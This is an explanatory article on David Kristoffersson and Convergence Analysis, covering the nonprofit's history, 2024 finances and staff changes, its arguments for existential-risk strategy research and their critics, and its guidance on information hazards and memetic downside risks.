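# David Kristoffersson on existential risk strategy at Convergence Analysis

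## Who is David Kristoffersson, and what is Convergence Analysis?

David Kristoffersson is the co-founder and chief executive of Convergence Analysis, a small nonprofit that studies how humanity can avoid catastrophe as it develops powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. He has a background in the software industry and began working with the group's other founder, Justin Shovelain, in 2017. Convergence is a US charity with an address in Berkeley, California. In March 2025 it had a team of nine, working from the UK, the US, Canada and Portugal.

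Convergence's writers assume readers know some terms. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good. Convergence publishes much of its work on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Many people there accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Kristoffersson has argued that people don't need to be longtermists to worry about a catastrophe that may come soon. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work.

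### From a collaboration to an institute

*Announcing Convergence Analysis* (Kristoffersson and Cheng, 2024) describes three stages in Convergence's history. From 2017 to 2021 it was a research collaboration between Kristoffersson and Shovelain, joined by others. They did what they call foundational research on reducing existential risk, and advised individuals and groups such as Lionheart Ventures. They published only "some findings", on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a related site with a strong interest in AI risk, so outsiders can judge only part of their work from those years. Kristoffersson also announced on the EA Forum an "unconference" on AI and existential risk strategy at the EA Hotel.

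The group's donation page, *Convergence Analysis*, still has a description that seems to date from this period. It says the group's core activity is building "stronger theoretical foundations" for reducing existential risk, which it calls strategy research. The risks it mentions include nuclear technology and bioengineering as well as AI.

Between 2021 and 2023 the founders prepared a research institution and hired a larger team. Little about this middle stage is public. Then, on 7 March 2024, Kristoffersson and Deric Cheng, an AI policy researcher who had come from software engineering, announced the relaunch of Convergence as an institute for AI scenario and governance research. They described a team of 10 with expertise in technical AI alignment, ethics, governance, hardware, computer science, philosophy and mathematics, and they set up three programmes:

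- Scenario research, later renamed AI Clarity, maps the paths that AI development might take and tests strategies against them. The first scenarios were ones in which TAI arrives in fewer than 15 years.
- Governance research takes policy proposals that are already in circulation and works out whether they are feasible, what they would achieve and what side effects they would have.
- AI Awareness tries to inform the public and policymakers through a book, a podcast and teaching.

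Kristoffersson and Cheng said the reason for the change was that timelines to advanced AI had shortened and society urgently needed clarity about what to do. Kristoffersson's own estimates also shortened. In a 2025 comment, Kristoffersson recalled using a deliberately conservative horizon of 50 years for a great technological transformation in a 2020 essay, while privately thinking in terms of 20 to 30 years. By 2025, the private estimate was about 10 years.

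With the relaunch, Convergence Analysis dropped nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens from its mission, and on the EA Forum it now describes its purpose as minimising the existential risk from AI. It also moved from theory to reports on particular policies, which a small team could finish quickly. Kristoffersson and Cheng promised several within three months, and two of the larger ones came out on time. A report on registering AI chips appeared on 12 April 2024, and a review of AI regulation followed on 28 May.

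Kristoffersson thinks EA and AI safety groups have done "a bit too much in-group hiring", and Convergence tried to recruit more widely. Candidates did not need to know the community's jargon or its prominent figures, but they did need to care about impact, to have thought seriously about AI risk and to accept fairly short timelines. The last requirement probably helps a small team agree on priorities. It also means that when Convergence staff conclude that short timelines deserve to be taken seriously, they were selected partly for being inclined to think so.

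### Money and staff

In March 2025 Convergence Analysis published its *2024 Impact Review*, an account of its first full year in its new form. The review is the most detailed public source on the organisation, but it is also a fundraising appeal that closes with a section on why donors should give. Convergence was well placed to know the figures on its money and staff. Its claims of influence on regulators in the US and the EU need separate checking, and are discussed later with Convergence's reports.

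Convergence counted 20 publications in 2024. The AI Clarity programme produced ten, totalling more than 170 pages, and the governance programme produced nine, totalling more than 300. The twentieth may be the book from the awareness programme.

The budget for the year was $950,000. Salaries and associated costs took $768,000 of it, or about four fifths. A conference on the economics of AI, Threshold 2030, cost $77,000, travel cost $25,000 and everything else came to $80,000, half of which went on publicity for the book. Against this Convergence raised about $800,000:

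| Source of funds, 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Earlier funders fulfilling commitments | $300,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, grant on concentration of power | $280,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $87,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, for the conference | $77,000 |
| New individual donations | $50,000 |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on AI risk, therefore supplied about 45% of the year's income. New individual donors supplied about 6%. An organisation funded this way depends on a few decisions by a small number of funders. Convergence Analysis acknowledged this in its hiring plans, as one of the first people it wanted to hire was a fundraiser who could find money outside the usual existential risk and EA sources.

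In March 2025, Convergence had only enough money to last until June. New individual donors had given $200,000 in January and February, but the projected budget for 2025 was $875,000. Convergence asked for $440,000 to reach the end of the year and another $440,000 for a six-month reserve, which together would have funded the nine-person team until July 2026. The review also set out two larger plans, one at $1.85 million with five more staff and one at $4.15 million with eleven more.

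Kristoffersson has written about fundraising from the applicant's side. Since funders rarely have time to explain individual rejections, Kristoffersson suggested in a forum comment that they score every application and publish the percentages that fell outside the funder's aims, had a flaw in their theory of change, or would have been supported if the funder had more money. Kristoffersson accepted that some applicants would tailor their applications to the criteria, but thought this would do little harm if the criteria were good.

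Kristoffersson and Cheng said in March 2024 that the team had 10 people, but a year later Convergence Analysis wrote that it had grown from eight to nine during 2024. Perhaps only one of the counts includes advisers or part-time staff. In 2024 Harry Day, the first chief operating officer, left and Michael Keough took over operations, while Gwyn Glasser joined as a researcher.

### After March 2025

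It is unclear whether Convergence closed its funding gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers about $34 million in recommended funding and has no entry for Convergence itself. The fund published most but not all of its recommendations, so the absence is weak evidence. Convergence does appear as the receiving charity for another project, Modeling Cooperation, which was recommended for $66,000, including a $26,000 pledge to match outside donations. So Convergence was still in use as a legal home for grants in 2025, but that doesn't show it could pay nine people.

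Kristoffersson appears to have stayed on. A copy of the EA Forum profile from June 2026 still lists Kristoffersson as "CEO of Convergence", although the line is undated and people often don't update such lines. The newest post on the profile is the Impact Review, and everything more recent is a comment on someone else's writing.

Convergence's largest initiative for 2025 was the AGI Social Contract, an effort to work out how an economy could support people once AI does most of the work. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* (Cheng, 2025) opened the initiative's series that April. The contributors included the economist Anton Korinek, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, and Deger Turan, the head of the forecasting platform Metaculus. Justin Bullock, who had been a senior researcher at Convergence a year earlier, also contributed, but he is listed under Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

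Cheng has since left as well. The forum profile *Deric Cheng* describes Cheng as "formerly" the AI governance lead at Convergence and now Director of Research at the Windfall Trust. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* says the nonprofit aims to build a worldwide safety net against unemployment caused by AI. Cheng had the new title by 27 January 2026, the date of the podcast episode *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI (with Deric Cheng)* (2026), and now also writes the Windfall Trust's newsletter.

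The AGI Social Contract seems to have left Convergence with its leader, Cheng. Cheng still runs it and calls it a consortium of experts but names no host organisation, so it is unclear whether it still has a formal link to Convergence. The fellowship is in a similar position. The Future Impact Group's *AI Policy*, a list of projects for research fellows, shows Cheng recruiting under Convergence's name for "Designing Economic Policies For A Post-AGI Economy", and Cheng reports having guided thirty fellows on such research. Convergence itself ran a second mentoring effort in early 2025, in which junior researchers studied AI and international security through the Supervised Program for Alignment Research.

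The person who led the governance programme and co-signed the relaunch has left, which is a large loss for a team of nine, and Bullock's new affiliation suggests that Bullock has left too. Convergence's budget, headcount and projects in late 2026 are unconfirmed, so its plans from March 2025 can't be taken as a description of its current work.

### The podcast, the book and the view counts

Christopher DiCarlo, a senior researcher at Convergence, has been the main figure in its public outreach. He hosts *All Thinks Considered*, a podcast on critical thinking and open dialogue. It released 23 episodes in 2024, close to the fortnightly schedule Convergence had announced. Guests have included Steve Omohundro and Robert Trager, who work on AI safety, and the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Peter Singer, who have a much wider audience.

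DiCarlo also wrote *Building a God*, a 352-page book for general readers on the history, benefits, risks and ethics of AI, published in January 2025. Convergence Analysis said that ten media outlets and educational platforms, including Politico, Forbes and CBS, featured its work around that time. It planned a book tour of the US and Canada starting in May 2025. In Toronto, it led two introductory courses on AI ethics with Toronto Metropolitan University.

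Convergence described the largest number in this part of the review, 184,000, as viewers on social platforms in the summary and as views on TikTok further down. One person can watch many clips, so the two differ. The second description is more likely to be right because platforms report views, and a view may last only a moment.

The figure shows that the clips had some circulation, but not whether anyone understood AI risk better afterwards. The episode count measures only output, and no audience figure is given with it. The newsletter gained a little over 200 subscriptions in the same year. This number is small, but it is a better sign of lasting interest because people subscribe deliberately, though it still doesn't show understanding. To measure that, Convergence would have had to question people before and after they saw the material, or compare them with people who had not seen it.

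Convergence Analysis drew one conclusion about the public, writing that its awareness work had "confirmed" that people are curious about AI but know little about it. That may well be true, and lecturers do learn something from the questions they get. But the review cites no survey, and people who choose to attend a talk on the future of AI are a poor sample of the public.

### Who wrote what

Kristoffersson's own output is much smaller than the institute's, and mostly older. Many of the institute's posts list "Convergence Analysis" alongside individual names, so readers could easily credit him, as chief executive, with all of them.

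*The 'far future' is not just the far future* (2020) is Kristoffersson's own short piece on why existential risk matters to people alive now. *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories* also appears among Kristoffersson's posts on the EA Forum, and *Information hazards: Why you should care and what you can do* appears among Kristoffersson's posts on LessWrong. Neither list shows co-authors, so a listing shows that Kristoffersson contributed to a piece but not whether anyone else did.

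Kristoffersson co-wrote the 2019 article that argues for strategy research, and used "we" when answering a critic of it. Kristoffersson and Cheng signed the relaunch announcement together. *Training Data Attribution* (January 2025), a report on tracing a model's outputs back to the data that shaped them, lists Cheng first, followed by the institute, Bullock and Kristoffersson. Kristoffersson also posted the institute's first research agenda on AI scenarios and the Impact Review.

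Colleagues wrote most of the rest. Cheng and Corin Katzke wrote *Soft Nationalization*, on how the US government might gain control over AI companies. Cheng and Elliot McKernon wrote the review of AI regulation in the US, China and the EU. Cheng is the only individual named on the chip registration report. The byline of the Threshold 2030 conference report lists Cheng, Bullock, Turan and McKernon, along with Convergence and Metaculus. Bullock edited *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which has 49 chapters by 75 contributors. Work on the handbook began in 2020, when Convergence was still a collaboration between its two founders, so it is only loosely a product of the institute. Kristoffersson's forum posts do not include the articles on AI timelines, scenario planning and theories of victory (explicit accounts of what success in AI governance would be).

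## Why does Kristoffersson say that reducing existential risk needs strategy research?

Convergence defines strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson proposed the definition in *A case for strategy research* (2019), which they wrote partly to explain why Convergence existed. They argued that people who want to reduce existential risk don't yet know which actions help and which do harm, and that finding out should take priority over other research on the subject.

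Siebe Rozendal wrote the text as a research assistant, Justin Shovelain provided many of the ideas, and Kristoffersson did a lot of the editing. Kristoffersson was therefore probably not the argument's main originator, though he signed it and defended it in the comments.

### The levels of research

Rozendal and colleagues sort research by how directly it guides action. Values, strategy and tactics form what they call a "spine", which leads down to implementation. Two other kinds of research support the spine.

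| Kind of work | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values research | What should we value? | Ethics that leads to the goal of minimising existential risk |
| Strategy research | How can we best achieve the goal? | Dividing resources among different existential risks |
| Tactics research | How should we carry out the plan? | Fostering trust between the US and Chinese governments on AI |
| Implementation | (acting on the answers) | Changing the minds of important decision-makers |
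| Informing research | What is the world like? | Estimating how large each risk is and when it might arrive |
| Improvement research | How can we do research better? | Asking what role intuitions should have in moral philosophy |

The boundaries are loose, and one project can belong to several rows. For example, research on prudent national AI policies can both inform strategy and answer a tactical question.

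Rozendal and colleagues use the example of gene writing to show why the middle of the spine matters. Someone who hears of an improved method for writing genes needs some strategic understanding to tell whether the news should change what they do. With that understanding, they can work out which important quantities the method affects, what might follow and how best to respond.

People who skip strategy still act on some view of how the world works, but they haven't examined it. One such view is that if something seems important, you should try to persuade influential people of it. Rozendal and colleagues think unexamined views like this are often wrong in a new field, where people have given them little thought and had no feedback on them.

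### From uncertainty to research

The argument applies when a community roughly knows its goal, further reflection is unlikely to change the goal much, and nobody has a clear idea how to reach it. Rozendal and colleagues thought existential risk reduction met all three conditions. To judge the third, they listed what people with a clear strategy would know: who the relevant actors are, what actions are available, how the future might develop from them, which sequences of actions make good plans, how to rank the plans, and that no important consideration is missing. They thought the field had only a basic understanding of each. No field could be sure that it had missed nothing important, but the other items are reasonable tests.

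New information can be very valuable under this much uncertainty. The field had already changed direction when people realised that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. Both realisations are examples of crucial considerations, which are ideas or facts that radically change which goals or actions look worth pursuing. Other questions were still open in 2019, such as how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse, and different answers would lead to substantially different priorities.

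People can also learn by acting, and Rozendal and colleagues accept that some things are hard to learn any other way, such as how receptive policymakers are. But approaching the wrong policymakers, or approaching them badly, may make governments less likely to take existential risk seriously, and that can be hard to undo. They think research is safer because its recommendations are general and there is more time to correct mistakes before anyone acts. They say strategy research can also do harm, for instance by spreading dangerous ideas.

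The weakest part of the argument is the inference that general recommendations are safer. A vague recommendation is less likely to be wrong, but also less useful. When a high-level recommendation is wrong, it can misdirect every plan based on it.

The article mainly recommends expanding the field, and it encourages donors to fund new strategy organisations. Convergence was one, so its founders had an interest in the conclusion. That is a reason to want evidence from outside the group, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

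### The S-curve model

Rozendal and colleagues suggest that the total value produced at each level (ethics, strategy and tactics) follows an S-curve over time, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The value of adding one more researcher depends on how steep the curve is at that moment, so it would be too simple to finish each level before starting the next.

Progress is slow at the start for two reasons. Researchers may not be clear about the level above, so they risk working on questions that turn out not to matter. The problems are also tangled and vague, so someone has to define the concepts and find the central questions. After that, each success tends to raise several good new questions, and progress speeds up. Later, the big questions have been answered or have proved intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, need information nobody has yet, or belong to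 a lower level. By then, an extra researcher does more good at the level below.

They condense this into the rule "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". Suppose, for example, that another year of ethics research would almost certainly not change the goal of reducing existential risk, while a year of strategy research could plausibly move half the field's money from one risk to another. The rule then favours strategy research. It applies only to additional effort, so some moral philosophers should continue working on ethics, and some people should already be working on tactics and implementation.

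The model is a reasonable way to organise the discussion, but Rozendal and colleagues did not fit it to the history of any field. People also can't use it to work out where on the curve they are. Two people can accept the model and still disagree completely about what to fund, because one thinks strategy research is just taking off and the other thinks it has levelled off.

### The exception for short timelines

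Strategy research takes time to produce results. Rozendal and colleagues accepted that the case for acting on current best guesses therefore grows stronger as an existentially risky event, such as the invention of human-level AI, becomes more likely to happen soon. They were very uncertain when such an event would happen, but were reluctant to act as if it would be soon because hurried actions, such as raising the alarm without nuance, often seemed harmful in the long run. They also thought that slower strategies probably had high expected value, even allowing for the chance that time would run out.

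They gave two other reasons why action might come first. If useful knowledge already exists but few people are willing and able to act on it, lobbying would do more good than research. "Damage control" would also be needed before a full strategy is ready if governments were about to adopt premature policies that are hard to reverse.

The exception matters more now that Kristoffersson has shortened his timeline from 20–30 years to about 10. A decade of foundational research would have left 10 to 20 years to use the results under the earlier estimate, but would now end as the transformation arrived. By the article's reasoning, the case for slow foundational work is now much weaker, and Convergence's turn towards shorter policy reports in 2024 fits that.

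Kristoffersson still thinks strategic questions matter. In a comment, Kristoffersson told someone who thought "we know what we need to know" that the right safety and governance work depends on what kind of AI people build and what humans do with it. Kristoffersson didn't want everyone to work on such questions but thought they deserved "very strong efforts". One example was value learning, or getting AI to learn what people value, which Kristoffersson now thought looked much easier than early AI safety advocates had expected. Even with little time left, someone who still holds the older view could work on the wrong problem. This is a good argument for strategy research that gives answers quickly, but a weaker one for research that needs a decade.

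### A prediction from a sceptic

The most detailed criticism came from Max, a commenter on Rozendal and colleagues' EA Forum article. Max agreed that the field faced substantial strategic uncertainty, but doubted that more strategy research would reduce it. Groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had already put resources into this work, and Max would have expected to be able to name more valuable results from the previous five years if another year of it were worth much. Max credited the research with some insights, including that existential risk from human activity is much higher than from natural causes. But the remaining questions seemed to Max either intractable or answerable only by people who knew a particular context closely.

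Max preferred informing research that had an obvious use. Max suggested collecting better data on the inputs and outputs of AI research, listing AI capability milestones for forecasters, and interviewing US officials about their understanding of AI. Max thought one could list 10 to 100 such projects whose answers would be worth paying significant sums for.

Kristoffersson conceded that the spine glossed over how levels influence one another, and that strategy research with no tactics or data behind it could not be useful. Kristoffersson also agreed that outside researchers could easily waste their time asking in the abstract how to divide money among existential risks, but was somewhat optimistic about smaller questions that would inform the division. Still, Kristoffersson thought strategy research needed less data than Max believed. The ideas behind existential risk reduction had come from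 research, Kristoffersson argued, and the field needed more of that type of work, done differently enough to produce new knowledge.

Max answered that many crucial considerations probably remained undiscovered, but that this type of research had already found almost all the ones it reliably could. Max added that Kristoffersson could prove this wrong "by delivering valuable strategy research outputs within the next few years". Kristoffersson agreed and said he hoped to deliver them "sooner rather than later", but that foundational research might need time. The qualification is fair, but it makes the test less clear, because a lack of results after a few years could mean either that Max was right or that the work needed longer.

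Max had pointed out that people can safely learn how a government works by studying it or interviewing its staff, and in a separate reply Rozendal agreed that the article should have warned against *changing* one's environment rather than interacting with it. Rozendal still saw a lot of strategy research to do, especially on questions that don't suit academic papers, such as which institutions are needed to reduce existential risk. Max had compared useful strategic work to executives debating in a meeting. Rozendal thought the best company strategies also drew on research, and noted that companies can check their strategies against profit, while groups working on existential risk have no measure as clear.

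Max placed strategy research near the top of the S-curve, where progress slows, and Kristoffersson placed it much lower. Convergence's output over the following year is some evidence about who was right.

### What the programme produced

Convergence Analysis's post *Four components of strategy research* explains how to do this research. It combines text by Shovelain, Rozendal, Michael Aird and Kristoffersson. Researchers first map the possible actions and their consequences, partly by looking for options between, beyond or at right angles to those they already have. They then combine actions into strategies, model what each strategy would cause, and rank the results.

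Because actions interact, it makes sense to combine them into packages before modelling their effects. For example, a funder could pay for PhDs in biosecurity, recruit senior researchers to the field, or introduce experts to policymakers. The three might achieve more together than separately, and the best sequence isn't obvious.

One reader found all this fairly intuitive and asked what was new. A member of the team replied that good models, such as supply and demand, often seem intuitive, and that making them explicit helps people think. That is true, but economists can use supply and demand to predict prices, while the four components are closer to a checklist.

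*State Space of X-Risk Trajectories* (Kristoffersson and Shovelain, 2020) is more ambitious. Shovelain developed the core ideas, and Kristoffersson was lead writer and editor. The paper represents the world as a point on a graph. In its example, the horizontal coordinate is the world's distance from "unfriendly" AI, which would mean an existential catastrophe, and the vertical coordinate is its distance from "friendly" AI, which would help make the future safe. As technology advances, the point moves, usually closer to one or both outcomes. When either coordinate falls below zero, the world has reached that outcome and stays there.

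Nobody knows exactly where the world is, so the full model uses probabilities. It starts with a probability for each possible position, then repeatedly applies a transition matrix, a table of the chances of moving from any position to any other. If *p*₀ is the starting distribution and *T* the matrix, the distribution after *t* steps is *T*ᵗ*p*₀. The result resembles a drifting random walk, and the probability that ends up across each axis is the chance of the corresponding outcome.

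The graph can help people find out what they disagree about. Two researchers may agree on how a safety programme would change the world's path but disagree on whether the change would be enough. If they draw their graphs, they may find that one of them starts the world much closer to unfriendly AI, which leaves no time for the programme to change its path.

A commenter on Shovelain and Kristoffersson's post found a less obvious use for it, in deciding which projects to fund. Suppose the world is 10 units from unfriendly AI and 100 from friendly AI, and a project brings friendly AI 5 units closer and unfriendly AI 1 unit closer. Ten such projects would bring about unfriendly AI with friendly AI still 50 units away, even though each helps safety five times as much as it adds danger. In this example, a project has to help at least ten times as much as it harms, and the commenter suggested that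 funders could refuse anything below that ratio.

Nobody knows the distances needed to use the rule, so although the published model can help clarify a disagreement, it can't be used to estimate a risk. Shovelain and Kristoffersson suggested several possible units for the distances, including hours of work, computing time and probability, but didn't choose one. They acknowledged that the model "won't do much good" unless someone calibrates it or combines it with more applied work. They planned to develop versions for particular risks and a software simulator.

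*Crucial questions for longtermists* (Aird, 2020) collects the questions that strategy research would have to answer. Aird wrote the post for Convergence Analysis, drawing partly on ideas and earlier writings by Shovelain and Kristoffersson, who also gave input. The post breaks broad topics into smaller questions. For example, its questions about the timing of work and donations include how people's leverage over the future will change, and then how neglected longtermist causes will be. Other questions concern how abruptly AI will develop, and whether a society that recovered from collapse would still be worse off in the long run.

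Aird focused on questions where a different answer would change what longtermists do, and left out those that practically all longtermists agree on. Readers can use the list to trace a disagreement about strategy to its source, and it links to existing work. He left the questions for others to answer.

All three pieces help people organise their thinking, and Aird's list is probably the most useful to someone new to the field. None reports a new crucial consideration or shows that a popular plan is harmful. This evidence seems to support Max's prediction more than Kristoffersson's hope, although Convergence published only part of its work from those years and the unpublished work may have been stronger.

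### Why the goal need not depend on the far future

The case for strategy research starts from the premise that existential risk should be reduced. Many people support that goal because an enormous number of people could live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that each century of delay in colonising our local supercluster, a large group of galaxies, loses the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives. This reason will not persuade readers who give no weight to people who may never exist.

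Kristoffersson (2020), in *The ‘far future’ is not just the far future*, argued that the goal doesn't need such numbers. Many people working on existential risk expected a great technological transformation within 50 years, which could bring either flourishing or catastrophe. The world's median age was 29.6 and life expectancy was 72.2 years, so most people alive then could expect to see at least part of that period, as could their children. Kristoffersson proposed dropping the phrase "far future" for this work, because it makes people think about how hard it is to influence distant events.

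Kristoffersson had modest evidence for the 50 years. He cited a 2017 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. He knew of no direct survey of people working on existential risk, and assumed that they held similar views. When a commenter objected that some of these people did not expect a transformation, Kristoffersson agreed, and said the post was meant to describe what a large majority believed, not to prove it.

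Another commenter, MichaelStJules, raised a harder problem based on person-affecting views of ethics, which hold that an outcome is good or bad only if it is good or bad for particular people. Some versions count only people alive now, or only those who will exist whatever we do. MichaelStJules thought the case for reducing existential risk was much weaker on these versions than the case for global health, where the evidence of what money achieves is far more robust. Other versions count the misery of future people but not the happiness that extinction would prevent. On these versions, preventing extinction might not be a priority and could even be bad, although preventing astronomical suffering could still matter greatly.

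The replies to Kristoffersson's post were about cost. The commenter Denkenberger cited two analyses in which work on AI safety and on alternative foods for disasters such as nuclear winter saved lives in the present generation more cheaply than global health work. The estimates were uncertain by orders of magnitude, but Denkenberger said they barely overlapped with those for global health. Michael Aird quoted a less favourable estimate by Gregory Lewis of about $10,000 per year of life saved, which is worse value than the best global health programmes but better than additional healthcare spending in rich countries.

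A made-up example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people who each had 40 years left to live, for a total loss of 320 billion years of life. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then save 3.2 billion years in expectation. If the cut cost $32 billion, each year of life would cost $10, which is very cheap. If it cost $32 trillion, each year would cost $10,000, about the same as Lewis's figure.

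The benefit is enormous even without future generations. The dispute is over whether money can reliably buy that percentage point, and at what price. MichaelStJules replied to Denkenberger that a sceptic could choose much lower figures for the risk, or for how far extra work reduces it, whereas the leading global health charities are supported by randomised trials. Kristoffersson's argument doesn't answer this objection, because it shows that living people have a great deal at stake, but not that existential risk work is the best way to help them.

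In May 2025, after someone wrote that prioritising existential risk seems to require longtermism, Kristoffersson called this "clearly incorrect", since people need only think the risk "is close enough in time". In the same comment, Kristoffersson cut the 50 years to 10. On the 2020 figures, a person of median age had roughly 43 years left. A catastrophe 50 years away would probably come after that person's death, while one 10 years away would take about 33 years of life. The shorter estimate therefore considerably strengthens the argument from living people, but it does not establish how much a given amount of money would reduce the risk.

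## When can sharing ideas or acting early do harm?

People who try to reduce existential risk can end up increasing it. Downside risk is the chance that an action meant to do good does harm, and it applies to publishing an idea or lobbying a government as much as to building a machine.

In a comment on an article about bureaucracy and AI, Kristoffersson wrote that adding capability to part of a society, whether an AI, a person or an institution, "isn't necessarily a good thing". He thought two arguments followed from this general premise. One is the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent can be very intelligent without having good goals. The other is that more powerful technology isn't automatically good for us.

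He applied this to safety work too. Someone had proposed experiments on making current AI systems do what people intend, and argued that they would hardly speed up AI because general AI spending was about 100 times larger. Kristoffersson, crediting Shovelain, replied that little of the general spending goes to work "close to AGI". Safety researchers may work closer to it, so each dollar they spend could speed up AGI more than average. He still favoured the experiments on balance.

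Kristoffersson also found it plausible that unforeseen effects are more often bad than good, perhaps because building is harder than destroying. But he agreed with another commenter that the effect of not acting depends on what would happen otherwise, so holding back also carries a downside risk.

### When true information is dangerous

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* is about exceptions to the common assumption that knowledge is good and that spreading it is right. An information hazard is a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea that a skilled person could develop without further help. Even well-known information can be an "attention hazard" if talking about it shows an attacker which of many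 possible methods is most promising.

*Information hazards: Why you should care and what you can do* (2020) is a practical guide to handling ideas that could do harm if shared. It builds on an earlier post by Justin Shovelain and Andrés Gómez Emilsson. Michael Aird and Shovelain wrote the guide for Convergence Analysis and thank Kristoffersson only for comments and edits.

Aird and Shovelain wrote for people who research advanced technologies or catastrophic risks, or who often think about them. Few of these people will discover anything catastrophic, but many more could do harm by passing on what others have discovered. For instance, warning national security officials about a technology they had never read about could prompt them to turn it into a weapon. Malicious people may also lack imagination, so an amateur could think of something they had missed. Nobody can take information back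 once it has spread. Aird and Shovelain thought that in extreme cases the expected harm from one disclosure could exceed all the good a person does in the rest of their life.

Worrying about every conversation would be paralysing, so they suggest a quick test. If the information has nothing to do with advanced technologies or catastrophic risks, people don't need to assess it further. Otherwise, they should consider its potency, which depends on how many people it could affect, how strongly and for how long. If its potency is high, they should also consider its "counterfactual rarity", or how few other people know it or would soon find it anyway.

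Suppose a student finds a flaw in an AI system that many hospitals use to schedule appointments, and an outsider could use it to cancel them. Potency is fairly high, since many patients could miss treatment. If the maker has already announced the flaw, rarity is low and secrecy achieves little. The student would do more good by helping hospitals install the repair, which Aird and Shovelain call an implementation-related response. If nobody else seems to know, the student should think harder about how to handle the information itself. The guide has nine options for this, ordered very roughly from least to most extreme:

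| Response | What the student might do |
|---|---|
| Share the information | Publish, if the flaw turns out to be trivial |
| Develop it without sharing it yet | Finish the investigation, then decide |
| Think more about the risks | Estimate how many appointments an attacker could cancel |
| Frame it carefully | Describe the flaw in dry language, as a reason for better testing |
| Share part of it | Say that the system needs an update, but not how the flaw works |
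| Share it with some people | Tell the maker and the hospitals |
| Avoid developing or sharing it | Drop the investigation |
| Monitor others | Check whether anyone else is close to finding the flaw |
| Make discovery by others less likely | Delete the notes |

The student could also help write a repair, or help hospitals get better at handling such reports. The best plan is probably to tell the maker, help with the repair and publish later. Complete silence would be worse, because it would leave the flaw for someone less scrupulous to find. Starting cautiously also keeps more options open, because publication can't be undone.

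Aird and Shovelain acknowledge that they don't say how to choose among the responses. Another problem is that, under the test, people needn't worry about hiding widely known information, even though attention hazards come from exactly that kind of information. In their example of national security officials, the technology was already in academic journals. The test works better if people ask how rare the information is among those who will hear it from them, rather than how rare it is in the world.

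People can also overuse the concept of information hazards. Aird wrote Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* partly because many people used the term without defining it, or misused it. He advised against applying it to, say, all of biological research, and suggested saying "potential information hazard" when there is no specific reason to expect harm.

The comments on the practical guide were mostly about how to keep secrets. One reader recommended borrowing from the rules for classified documents, such as having a central authority decide how sensitive each item is, though the full system would be too burdensome for a small group. Another quoted the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, who suggested telling three trusted people first and then gradually widening the circle, as software companies do with a new feature. Critch thought even a 1% chance of causing extinction should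 prompt this gradual sharing, because many people may be taking similar chances. If 100 people each independently took a 1% chance, the probability that at least one caused a catastrophe would be about 63%.

A third commenter proposed making a dangerous idea seem ridiculous or uninteresting so that nobody would look into it. A research community that misled people this way would have trouble getting them to believe its warnings. Keeping an idea secret without deceiving anyone also has a drawback, because critics can't correct an argument they haven't seen.

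### How a harmless idea can become harmful

An idea can also do harm after other people have changed it. Convergence calls unintended harms that arise as ideas evolve "memetic downside risks". People alter ideas as they repeat them, and pass on some versions more than others. Convergence says this can push ideas towards simplicity, salience, usefulness or perceived usefulness.

Suppose a researcher writes, "If current trends continue, there is perhaps a 20% chance that AI could do most office work within ten years, so governments should study how to support people who lose their jobs." Readers remember a simpler version, that AI will do most office work within ten years. A headline writer makes it more salient by announcing the end of office jobs. A software company finds the claim useful for persuading employers to replace staff early. A student finds it useful for choosing a career and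 drops out of an accounting course, even though the researcher thought AI probably would not be able to do most office work by then.

The original claim was true, or at least careful, and nobody needed to hide it. The harm came from later versions, some of them false. An information hazard differs mainly in that the information does damage because it is true. A researcher who applied the potency and rarity test only to the original claim could miss the danger.

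Convergence concludes that people trying to improve the world should be more careful about what they communicate and how. In the example, the researcher could write a short version that remains accurate when people repeat it, such as "AI will probably not replace most office workers this decade, but we should prepare in case it does." However, a careful sentence may spread less than an alarming one. It's also hard to predict how people will change an idea, so someone who took the advice too far would never publish anything.

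Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson, in *Why Care About Meme Hazards and Thoughts on How to Handle Them*, had used a broader category that covered harm from both true information and false claims. One reader objected strongly to the name "meme hazard" because "memetic hazard" already meant something narrower, and compared the result to having a Council of Europe, a Council of the European Union and a European Council. The complaint is fair, since the writers were trying to make communication safer.

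### The harms of strategy research

These concerns also applied to Convergence's own work. When Rozendal and colleagues argued for strategy research in 2019, they identified three ways such research could do harm.

Mapping possible catastrophes can create information hazards, because researchers may discover new catastrophes, and describing them could inspire malicious or careless people. Publishing a plan can also help opponents block it. Rozendal and colleagues generally advised against publicly naming groups whose goals conflict with one's own, unless those groups already know about the plan.

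Their second concern was that research could cause confusion. Bad research makes good research harder to find, and researchers who exaggerate how little anyone knows may persuade careful people to hold back while less careful people take the lead. Convergence's own work could carry this last risk, because its main message was that the field faced great strategic uncertainty.

The third was waste, which is probably the most common of the three, though the least dramatic. The people and money spent on a strategy project could have done more good elsewhere, and it is hard to tell even afterwards whether the project achieved anything. Rozendal and colleagues thought it very likely that some projects would be wasted, and suggested evaluating research organisations, including their own, to reduce the problem.

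### Who takes part in the discussion

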